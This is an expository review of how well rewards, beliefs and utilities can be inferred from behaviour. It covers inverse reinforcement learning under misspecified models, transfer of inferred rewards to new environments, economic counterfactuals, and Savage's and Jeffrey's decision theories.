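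The bound gives little protection even in a fairly generous case. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $c = 0.1$ and a single unknown reward between −10 and 10, the bound on the squared error is 80,000 times $\Delta_P$. The squared error can't exceed 400, so the bound is informative only if $\Delta_P$ is below 0.005. For an event like a breakdown, the observer would have to know the probability she assigns to it to within a quarter of a percentage point.

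Hong and colleagues' experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. In one experiment, a simulated person crosses a grid towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a safer stopping place worth 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, but the person believes the chance is lower, a bias that psychologists call the illusion of control. She therefore heads for the goal when the stopping place would be wiser, and an observer who assumes that she knows the real risk may overestimate how much she values the goal. Across three grids, when the predicted policy was close to the actual one, the error in the inferred value was also small.

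They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad whose location the observer must infer. In one version, the simulated player misjudged how strongly the engines push. In another, they trained a policy to imitate ten real people, who tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the human policy, the inferred pad location became more accurate.

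These tests show that moderate errors about beliefs need not ruin the inference when only one number is unknown. Inferring only the value of the goal or the position of the pad leaves no room for shaping or redistribution, so a mistake about beliefs can distort the answer along only one dimension. The human test also improved the observer's model by mixing in the policy being modeled, which would not be available in a real application.

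The main disagreement is about whether an observer can set aside ambiguity about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best reward because they treat ambiguity as separate from errors in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best reward, that the curvature condition is hard to interpret, and that rewards with similar parameters can rank policies very differently. Hong and colleagues themselves give a three-by-three grid in which a natural policy violates the curvature condition. Moving up is the best action when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

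| | Skalse and Abate (2024) | Hong and colleagues | Viano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards considered | All functions of state, action and next state | A family with one best fit and enough curvature | Bounded functions of the state |
| Can the person be wrong about her environment? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What has to be accurate | The ranking of all policies | The reward's parameters | The learner's performance |
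| Effect of a small error about transitions | No guarantee below a distance of 0.5 | Squared error at most proportional to it | Loss at most proportional to it |

The recipe for $r$ suggests that the two questions can't be separated for an error about beliefs. The uniqueness and curvature assumptions both rule out any family of rewards in which the observer can change $V$ freely without changing the predicted behaviour. If he can't, the error in the lift example is 10 times the error in the probability, and it shrinks as he learns more about her beliefs. If he can change $V$ this way, behaviour that he predicts perfectly may still fit rewards that rank her options in opposite orders in the real world.

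## What goes wrong when the model improves or the environment changes

With the modified cost, the maintenance software makes the right choices because two errors cancel. It uses an up-front patch cost of 5 instead of 1 and a patch failure rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Suppose someone uses the repair records to correct the failure rate but leaves the cost alone. The software now computes 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 for a patch that really costs 6 on average. In situation B it therefore replaces the large pump for 8, which costs 2 more per job on average than before the model improved.

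A smaller improvement would have done no harm. The software calculates the cost of a patch as $5 + 10\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted failure rate, so the cost stays below 8 until $\hat{p}$ reaches 0.3. An engineer who raised the predicted rate from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.25 would see no change in the crew's decisions, and might reasonably expect the next improvement to be safe too.

### The error after a change of model

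Let $\hat{P}$ be the model for which the engineer worked out the modified cost $\hat{c}$, and $\tilde{P}$ the model that replaces it. A planner that looks one step ahead, with $V^*$ as its terminal cost, now gives each action the value

$$\hat{c}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') = Q^*(s,a) + e(s,a),$$

$$e(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[\tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right] V^*(s').$$

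The error $e$ is the discounted difference between the two models' expectations of $V^*$. If the new model is exact, $e$ equals the correction the engineer added to the cost. The planner then counts the extra failures twice, once through the cost and once through the model. For the pump, the error is (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.

An error this large need not change a decision. If $a^*$ is the best action, the planner wrongly prefers another action $a$ only when

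$$e(s,a^*) - e(s,a) > A^*(s,a),$$

where $A^*(s,a)$ is the extra long-run cost of $a$. Errors that are the same for every action cancel, and so do no harm. In situation B, the error is 4 for patching and 0 for replacing, and replacing costs only 2 more than patching, so the decision changes. If replacing the large pump cost 11, the crew would still patch it. In situation A the error makes patching look even worse than it is, but replacing was the right choice anyway.

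Planning further ahead lets in more errors. The terms of a longer plan still telescope as they did in the proof of Gros and Zanon's theorem, but each step now leaves its own $e$ behind, so the planner's total contains the extra sum

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, e(\hat{s}_k,a_k)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this can grow to ten times the largest single error.

The linear-quadratic example shows how badly a correct model can behave. The real system follows $s' = s + a$, the wrong model was $s' = 2s + a$, and the modified cost was $-5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2$. With the wrong model, the planner chose the optimal action, $a = -s/2$. With the exact model and a one-step horizon, it minimises

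$$-5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2 + 2(s+a)^2 = -3s^2 + 4a^2,$$

so it chooses $a = 0$. The state never moves, and the system incurs a cost of $s^2$ at every step forever. With a two-step horizon, the computed cost of the first action is $-8s^2 - 10sa - a^2$, which falls without limit as the action gets larger. The planner then has no best action at all.

The environment can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the can robot gets a new battery that survives nine in ten low-battery searches. The planner's model, which used to be too optimistic, is now correct. But the planner still has a rescue penalty of 10, so it keeps sending the robot home to recharge. Starting with a high battery, the robot earns 12.5, whereas it would earn 16.2 if the planner used the owner's penalty of 3.

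An engineer who kept the original cost function can go back to it. Mallick and colleagues' district heating controller does this whenever it refits its model.

### Rewards used in a new environment

People often infer a reward so they can use it under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data can't show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what car owners want under the existing tax and simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

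Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that there is no general guarantee that an inferred reward will still be right once conditions change. Their results on misspecification concerned an observer who was wrong about the transition probabilities, but here the observer makes no mistakes. He knows what the person believes and how she chooses, and he has unlimited data. If she follows one of the usual softmax models, the reward he infers will rank all policies correctly in the environment where he watched her.

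But if the transition probabilities in the new environment differ in even one state, the guarantee no longer holds. For any observed behaviour, there are two rewards that both fit it perfectly but rank policies in the new environment in almost exactly opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove the same for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next.

In the earlier lift example, rewards that average zero at a 10% breakdown rate have no effect on the woman's choices, however large they are. If a service lowers the rate to 9%, the rewards no longer average zero, so we can't use her past behaviour to bound how much the service changes the lift's value to her.

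An observer could exclude such rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on the present state and action. Some ambiguity would remain, because he could still add any function $h$ of the state to the value function he ascribes to her. Let $P_1$ be the transition probabilities where he watched her and $P_2$ those in the new environment. Adding $h$ changes the inferred reward by

$$h(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h(s')] = \Big(h(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[h(s')]\Big) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[h(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h(s')]\Big).$$

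The first bracket is potential shaping in the new environment, so it doesn't change any decisions there. The second part has the same form as the engineer's error $e$, with $h$ in place of $V^*$, and $h$ could be anything.

### Predictions that don't require the true reward

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) start from the same ambiguity but ask the narrower question of when a counterfactual is identifiable. A *counterfactual* is a prediction of what would happen if some condition changed. It is identifiable if every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction, even if nobody can tell which of those rewards is true.

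Their main example is a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to operate in a market. It pays an entry cost when it enters, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Demand is high, medium or low. Economists can't infer all three amounts from the firm's choices, so they commonly set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

The first three columns of numbers below give the true amounts and what an economist would infer under each assumption. The other columns give the predicted chance, after each of three changes, that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low. Before any change, that chance is 73.0%.

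| | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost | Entry subsidy of 0.9 | Entry subsidy of 10% | New demand pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 80.3% | 72.5% | 87.0% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 120 | 0 | 80.3% | 99.8% | 87.0% |

All three sets of amounts fit the original behaviour exactly, because they differ only by potential shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero lowers the value of being in the market by 10, and setting the fixed cost to zero raises it by 110.

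A subsidy of 0.9 adds the same known amount to each set of values and leaves the shaping terms unchanged, so the predictions agree. A 10% subsidy reduces the entry cost but not the scrap value or the fixed cost, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. If the economist has set the scrap value to zero, the inferred entry cost is negative, so the subsidy acts as a tax and the model predicts less entry. If the economist has set the fixed cost to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35 instead of 0.9, and the model predicts that firms will keep entering and leaving to collect it.

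The new demand pattern makes high, medium and low demand equally likely in every period. This changes the transition probabilities, which normally makes a prediction unidentifiable. The prediction is identifiable here because the economist knows how profits depend on demand and assumes that the three unknown amounts don't depend on it. The unknown function $h$ then depends only on whether the firm is in the market. The firm's choice to enter or leave determines this in the same way under the new pattern, so both expectations of $h$ are equal and the error is zero. This argument would fail if scrap values rose and fell with demand.

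Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that economists can predict how people will respond to only a few kinds of changes in payoffs, whatever the transition probabilities. These include adding known amounts and multiplying every payoff by the same number. Economists can also predict what people will do if they lose an option, provided the consequences of the other options stay the same.

They found the same contrast in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. One estimate followed earlier research in setting some of the costs of switching land use to zero. The other used the resale price of land as a measure of the value function, which leaves no freedom to choose $h$. The price data led them to reject the assumption that those costs were zero, but both estimates predicted the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns. The two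 predictions for a fertiliser tax, which would raise the cost of replanting, differed even on whether planting would increase or decrease.

Predicting behaviour is also easier than predicting who benefits. If a policy doubled all the firm's payoffs, every set of amounts in the table would predict the same behaviour, but the sets would give different estimates of how much a firm already in the market had gained. This matters for any system that uses inferred preferences to help people, because it has to estimate how good the results are for them.

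Data that don't settle a question may still narrow the range of answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) calculates the full range of predictions consistent with the data and some mild assumptions, such as that entry costs are positive. The paper applies this method to an earlier comparison of export subsidies, which had found that subsidies for export revenue gave the best return and subsidies for entry costs the worst. That ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if scrap values were assumed to be the same in all states. Without that assumption, subsidies for entry costs could be the best.

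### Watching experts in several environments

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by watching experts with the same reward in different environments, since the inferred reward must fit all of their behaviour. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities being considered. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed that rewards inferred in two environments are certain to lead to the true optimal policy in a third if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

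They tested this on a simulated grid where the wind pushes the agent one step in addition to its own move. The agent can't influence the wind, and they prove that this makes the reward unidentifiable no matter how many experts the observer watches. But a reward inferred from four experts, each used to a different mix of winds, produced optimal behaviour in a mix that none of them had faced. In a simulated model of corporate investment, they inferred a reward from firms facing two levels of volatility in productivity. That reward correctly predicted behaviour when volatility was 15 times the higher level.

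These results don't contradict Skalse and Abate, whose theorems concern a single environment and allow the reward to depend on the next state. Rolland and colleagues use several environments and assume the reward doesn't depend on the next state. They also assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly, and that each expert knows how its own environment works. If an expert had mistaken beliefs, the same problem would arise as with the woman who wrongly fears the lift.

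*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the assumption that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly, and gives an algorithm that learns from a limited number of demonstrations. It proves that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any transition probabilities if the experts' environments are different enough. It also gives a condition under which a reward learned from only one expert transfers when the environment changes slightly.

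Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in every available environment in turn, then pick whichever environment should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers. They also prove that this number doesn't grow with the number of environments available.

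### Corrections that shrink as the model improves

Some compensating objectives keep working in a new environment because of how the designer writes them. Sorg and colleagues tested this by moving their simulated bird from the dark room to a windy world. A fan on one square blows away from the worm, and a bird on that square fails to move as intended 95% of the time. The bird's model assumes that the bird's next location doesn't depend on where the worm is, which is false on the fan's square. With the designer's reward, the bird tries to push past the fan, although it would do better to walk around it.

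| Worms eaten per step | Dark room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Reward tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Reward tuned for the windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that takes the long way | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The reward tuned for the dark room did almost as well in the windy world as the reward tuned for that world, and more than twice as well as the designer's reward. A reward with rounded weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for seldom-tried actions also worked well in both worlds.

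The reward carries over because its largest term penalises model error wherever it occurs, rather than penalising dark rooms or any particular square. Since the bird averages its prediction errors over time, the penalty is close to zero wherever the model is right. So if the bird had a correct model, most of the compensation should disappear by itself, leaving mainly the reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues didn't test this, and they describe the move between the two worlds as a small and preliminary illustration. The worlds are also very similar, since in both the bird's model fails in one place that the bird can walk around.

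The maintenance crew could write its correction the same way. The software could add 10 times the gap between the recorded and predicted failure rates to the cost of a patch, instead of a fixed 4. The addition is 4 with the wrong model and 0 with the correct one, so the computed cost of patching is 6 either way. This requires good records of how often patches fail, and an engineer who had those could correct the model instead.

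When the model improves, modifier adaptation makes one mistake and then corrects it. In the earlier example, the plant's cost was $(u-3)^2$ and the modifier had settled at −4. If engineers replace the model with the exact one, the software minimises $(u-3)^2 - 4u$ and moves the plant from its optimum at 3 to a setting of 5, which raises the cost from 0 to 4. It then compares the model's slope with the plant's again, finds no difference, sets the modifier to zero and returns to 3.

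The exact correction weights each error in the model by its effect on $V^*$. The bird's penalty is cruder because it ignores that effect. If the bird's model also predicted the colour of the walls, and kept getting it wrong in one corridor, the penalty would give the bird a reason to avoid that corridor even if it was the quickest way to the worm.

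## Whether choices alone can fix beliefs and utilities

The methods for transferring a reward to a new environment assumed that the observer knew what each expert believed. The observer might try to infer these beliefs from choices too. For example, if the woman who takes the stairs will bet money that the lift will break down, she presumably thinks a breakdown is fairly likely.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known theory of this kind in 1954. It describes a decision with a set of *states* of the world, a set of *outcomes*, and *acts* that assign an outcome to each state. A bet on the lift, for example, pays £10 in the states where it breaks down and nothing in the others. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, she ranks each act $f$ by its expected utility,

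$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where the probability function $p$ is unique and the utility function $u$ is unique except for its zero and its unit. This seems to say that an observer who watches enough bets can work out exactly what she believes. Three arguments suggest that he can't.

### A bet on an operation

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses at length a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

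Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and that money would be worth only a third as much to him if she died. He is then indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if she lives and one that pays £300 if she dies. A decision theorist who assumes that a pound is worth the same to him either way would conclude that he thinks survival is three times as likely as death. That would put her chances at 75%, when he actually puts them at 50%.

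More bets won't reveal the mistake. Each row of this table predicts the same choice between any two tickets:

| | Chance she lives | Chance she dies | Value of £1 if she lives | Value of £1 if she dies | Chance × value, lives | Chance × value, dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His real attitudes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The decision theorist's account | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
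| A pessimist's account | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The argument has two premises. One is that bets reveal only how a person ranks acts. The other is that a state's probability enters the expected utility formula only as a multiplier of the utility of what happens in that state. It follows that for any other probabilities $q$ that are positive in every state, we can write

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right].$$

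The right-hand side is the expected utility of someone with beliefs $q$ and the utility function in brackets, which varies with the state. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. The two sides are equal for every act, so the two people make the same choices. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could therefore give everyone who obeys Savage's axioms the same beliefs, such as equal probabilities for all states, and explain all the differences in their choices by utility.

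Choices don't even show which states a person thinks impossible. In another of Baccelli's examples, you ask a local expert who will win a foreign election. She expects a certain candidate to win, but thinks his winning would be such a disaster that no payment would then matter to her. She sees no point in betting on him at any odds, so you would conclude from her bets that he has no chance.

### Savage's convention

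Some of Savage's axioms are meant to keep utility independent of the state, and they do exclude some cases where it isn't. One axiom requires a person to rank outcomes the same way in every state he thinks possible. Mr Smith would violate it if his wife's death would make him so unworldly that he preferred less money to more.

Or suppose her death would make him more cautious, so that £$x$ would be worth $x$ to him if she lived but only $\sqrt{x}$ if she died. Suppose also that one particular way she could survive has a probability of 1/10, and her death has a probability of 1/2. He would rather stake a £100 prize on that kind of survival than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. With a £9 prize he would switch, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Another of Savage's axioms forbids such switches, since the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event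 seems more likely.

But if money is simply worth a third as much in one state, Mr Smith still prefers more to less there, so he never switches and satisfies every axiom. To get a unique probability, Savage also needs the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, stresses that the axioms don't imply this convention and that nobody can test it with choices among Savage's acts. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Partially Ordered Preferences*, call it "ineffable" in the language of such choices.

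It isn't even clear which outcomes the convention should treat as constant. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with bets in two currencies. Suppose a trader considers two states, one in which a pound buys one euro and one in which it buys two. She is indifferent between a ticket for £100 in one state and a ticket for £100 in the other. If we treat pounds as constant in value, we conclude that she thinks the states are equally likely. But a ticket for €100 is worth £100 to her in the first state and £50 in the second, so if we treat euros as constant, we conclude that she thinks the first state is twice as likely. Both accounts obey the convention and fit all her choices. They can't both be right about her beliefs, because a pound and a euro can't both have constant value when the exchange rate differs between the states.

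Watching how people respond to evidence doesn't separate their beliefs from their utilities either. Suppose a scan gives Mr Smith a result that is twice as likely if his wife is going to live. His odds on her survival rise from even to 2 to 1. Because money is worth a third as much to him if she dies, he now bets like someone who has odds of 6 to 1 and values money equally in both cases. The decision theorist, who thought his odds were 3 to 1, also doubles them and gets 6 to 1, so his bets match her prediction. Karni proves that this happens with any evidence and any rescaling of the utilities.

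Treating £100 with a living wife and £100 as a widower as different outcomes, so that each can have a fixed utility, creates a problem for Savage's proof. The proof requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. If "lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, there must be an act that delivers it when the weather is cold. Mr Smith would likewise need a view about a ticket that pays £100 with his wife alive in the state where she dies, which nobody could offer him.

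### What remains when probability and utility won't separate

Baccelli notes that choices fix beliefs less well than desires. Rescaling utility in a state doesn't change how a person ranks outcomes there or how averse to risk she is. For any state that affects her choices, these facts are the same in every account that fits those choices. Her choices don't fix how the value of a pound in one state compares with its value in another. Baccelli says most decision theorists have never wanted more from a measure of utility than the ranking and risk aversion within each state.

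An assistant that corrects people's beliefs needs to know more than their choices. Suppose it has adopted the decision theorist's account of Mr Smith, and then learns from hospital records that the operation succeeds half the time. It decides that he has been too optimistic and replaces the probability of 3/4 it had attributed to him with 1/2, but keeps the utilities. Offered the choice between a ticket that pays £100 if she lives and one that pays £200 if she dies, it takes the second for him, because the chances are equal and £200 is more. But Mr Smith believed all along that the chance was 1/2, and he values a pound a third as much if she dies. By his own standard, the first ticket is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the second only 0.5 × 200/3 ≈ 33, so he would have chosen better without help.

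The statistician Herman Rubin responded to the problem in 1987 with a theory that doesn't require the separation at all. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes how it works. Rubin begins with the options a person would pick from each available set, and allows her to randomise among them. Five axioms give her a utility function $U_i$ for each state $i$ when she knows which state she is in. A sixth, equivalent to Savage's principle that she can ignore states where two acts have the same result, gives her an overall utility

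$$U = \sum_i w_i\,U_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ need not be probabilities. Multiplying $U_i$ by a positive number $\alpha_i$ leaves her choices within state $i$ unchanged, so even if she has a probability $\pi_i$ for the state, only the product $w_i = \pi_i\alpha_i$ appears in the sum. The last two columns of the table give Mr Smith's weights, 1/2 and 1/6.

Rubin compared this with decisions made for a group. An economist who adds up different people's utilities has to decide how much a unit of one person's utility counts against a unit of another's, and can't determine this from their individual choices. Comparing Mr Smith's utility with his wife and his utility without her raises a similar problem. Rubin didn't think this was a defect. A person can act coherently by maximising the weighted sum without saying how much of a weight is belief. But if the facts turn out differently, nobody can tell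 her which part of the weight to change, except where new evidence bears on it through Bayes' rule.

### Preferences among propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by giving up Savage's division into states, outcomes and acts. In his theory, people have preferences among propositions, such as "I pass the exam". A proposition is as desirable as the average of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is. If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, then

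$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

The person considers real possibilities and keeps her actual beliefs about how they come about, so she doesn't need to imagine lemonade for hot weather arriving on a cold day.

Her preferences still contain some information about probability. Suppose a student waiting for an exam result is indifferent between failing on a rainy day and failing on a dry one. To find out which she thinks more likely, we ask her to compare "I fail and it rains, or I get a distinction" with "I fail and it's dry, or I get a distinction". The likelier kind of failure lowers an option's average value more, so she is indifferent between the two options only if she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely given that she fails. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that one of the theory's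 axioms requires this test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use in place of the distinction, provided she isn't indifferent between it and the other two.

The test works only for propositions she likes equally. We can't learn from it, or from anything else in her preferences, whether she thinks a distinction is more likely than a failure.

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated exactly how much freedom remains. The theorem assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones, as "I fail" divides according to the weather, so no proposition describes a final outcome. Let $P$ and $U$ fit the preferences, and let $T$ be the proposition that is true whatever happens. Another pair fits if and only if

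$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[\,cU(A)+d\,], \qquad U'(A) = \frac{aU(A)+b}{cU(A)+d}$$

for some numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that satisfy three conditions:

- $ad - bc > 0$, which keeps the ranking in the right order;
- $cU(T) + d = 1$, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1;
- $cU(A) + d > 0$ for every proposition $A$ that the person thinks possible, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

When $c = 0$, this is just the usual freedom to choose the zero and unit of utility. A nonzero $c$ also changes the probabilities.

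To work a case, it helps to follow Broome and set the utility of $T$ to zero in both pairs. Then $b = 0$ and $d = 1$, which leaves $P' = P(1+cU)$ and $U' = aU/(1+cU)$. Suppose the student thinks she has a 1/4 chance of a distinction, a 1/2 chance of a pass and a 1/4 chance of failing, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and cares about nothing else. Take $a = 1$ and $c = 1/2$:

| | $P$ | $U$ | $P'$ | $U'$ | Probability × utility, either pair |
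|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Pass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 | −0.25 |

The student described by $P'$ and $U'$ is more confident than the original student and dreads failure more, but her preferences are the same. "I pass or fail", for instance, has a utility of −1/3 in the original pair and −0.4 in the new one, so it ranks below a pass and above a failure in both. "I get a distinction or fail" has a utility of 0 in both, so it ties with a pass, even though the original student thinks distinction and failure equally likely and the new one thinks distinction three times as likely as failure.

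The new pair works because it leaves the product of probability and utility unchanged. Both $P$ and this product add up when we combine mutually exclusive propositions. $P'$ is $P$ plus half the product, so it adds up too, and dividing the product by $P'$ gives another proper average. Savage's critics can rescale each state separately, but here only the number $c$ can change the probabilities, and it must raise them for everything better than average if it lowers them for everything worse.

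### When only one probability function fits

Probabilities must stay positive, which limits $c$. For the student, $1 + cU$ must be positive when $U$ is 1 and when it is −1, so $c$ must lie between −1 and 1. If some propositions had utilities of 10 and −10, $c$ would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. When utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, $c$ must be 0. The probabilities are then unique, and utility is as well fixed as in Savage's theory.

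An observer would have trouble telling whether he is in this fortunate case. Broome notes that a utility function that is unbounded in only one direction can always be transformed into one that is bounded in both, so unbounded utility needn't mean extreme desirability. He also complains that nobody has explained intuitively which preferences give utilities that are unbounded in both directions. Such preferences must have no best or worst proposition, but that isn't enough. Jeffrey gives a condition that identifies them exactly, but Broome finds it opaque.

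Gambles would also narrow the range. Suppose the student could choose between a guaranteed pass and a fair coin toss, with a distinction for heads and a failure for tails. Under the original pair, she is indifferent, since the average of 1 and −1 is 0. Under the new pair, she prefers the pass, because the average of 0.67 and −2 is about −0.67. Savage's theory gets its tighter result from many such comparisons. But examiners don't award grades by coin toss, and Jeffrey considered it an advantage of his theory that it doesn't rely on what people would prefer if the world worked differently. The gamble also wouldn't avoid Mr Smith's problem, because we would still have to assume that a distinction won by a coin toss means as much to her as one she earned.

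### Why divide preferences into beliefs and values?

If several ways of dividing beliefs from values fit a person's choices equally well, it is odd that people think in terms of one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this puzzle in a 2009 forum post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. He pointed out that the division matters because we usually think that beliefs can be right or wrong and are less sure that values can. Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have an AI work out what humanity would want, in part by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones while treating their values with much more respect. What the AI replaced would therefore depend on what it classified as a belief.

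Wei Dai based part of the puzzle on an observation by another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, that two probability functions can represent preferences just as well as a probability function and a utility function. The student's table is an example. The ratio $P'/P$ is 1.5 for a distinction, 1 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure, and she prefers whichever proposition has the higher ratio. This representation has no utility function, and nothing in it shows whether $P$ or $P'$ describes her beliefs.

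In the replies, Nesov suggested that beliefs concern what the environment could do and values concern what the agent should do, and that the two swap when viewed from the environment's side. He thought the choice of representation was not very interesting because it doesn't affect behaviour. Wei Dai answered that the choice does matter for Yudkowsky's proposal, and that if Nesov was right that it is arbitrary, this was an argument against the proposal.

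Wei Dai offered two tentative answers. First, a mind with one probability function and one utility function has to update only the probabilities when it learns something, while a mind with two probability functions has to update both. Second, if people share their starting probabilities and differ only in utility, someone who knows more about a subject can report a conclusion without passing on all the evidence. He thought these advantages might have led natural selection to favour minds that divide their preferences this way.

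Another contributor argued that a mind can reuse beliefs for induction, planning and imagining alternatives only if it stores them separately from values. A sea slug or a robot vacuum cleaner would gain too little from such reuse to justify the extra machinery. This is probably the most promising of the replies, because it gives a reason for keeping beliefs and values separate. It also fits the earlier contrast between a model that supports many objectives and one tuned for a single objective, which need not represent the world accurately at all.

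Others denied that people separate beliefs from utilities. One of them gave the example of a dog that barks less after being repeatedly prodded with a hot poker for barking. We can say that the dog now expects barking to hurt, or that it now likes barking less. If learning has merely weakened the connections that lead to barking, neither description is more accurate. Someone replied that only the dog's beliefs changed, because it had always disliked pain. This describes the dog neatly, but it assumes that beliefs and utilities are separate, which is the point in dispute.

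These answers base the division between beliefs and utilities on evidence about how minds evolved, store information or communicate, rather than on choices.

### When the planner is unknown as well

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that people maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They ask whether an observer who knows a person's complete policy can work out her reward function. Their "planner" is any function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner therefore includes her false beliefs, biases and mistakes, as well as how she plans. A pair $(p,R)$ fits her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

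Any reward function $R$ is compatible with an agent's policy $\pi$, because at least one planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of this trivial. They add that an assistant can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. For any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its loss, compared with the best policy for that reward, at least half the largest possible loss.

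Results like this usually have a standard cure, which is to prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but we don't take most of them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help here. They describe three degenerate pairs, which for the woman who takes the stairs would be:

- *An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.* She wants nothing and would take the stairs whatever she wanted.
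- *A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.* Her reward is 1 for whatever her policy does, here taking the stairs, and 0 for anything else.
- *An anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.* Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so she always does what she likes least.

They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

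1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can construct each degenerate pair with a few short instructions. So the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
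4. A reasonable pair, meaning one that people would accept as an account of her wants and failings, has to contain a great deal of information that isn't in the policy. So it is more complex.

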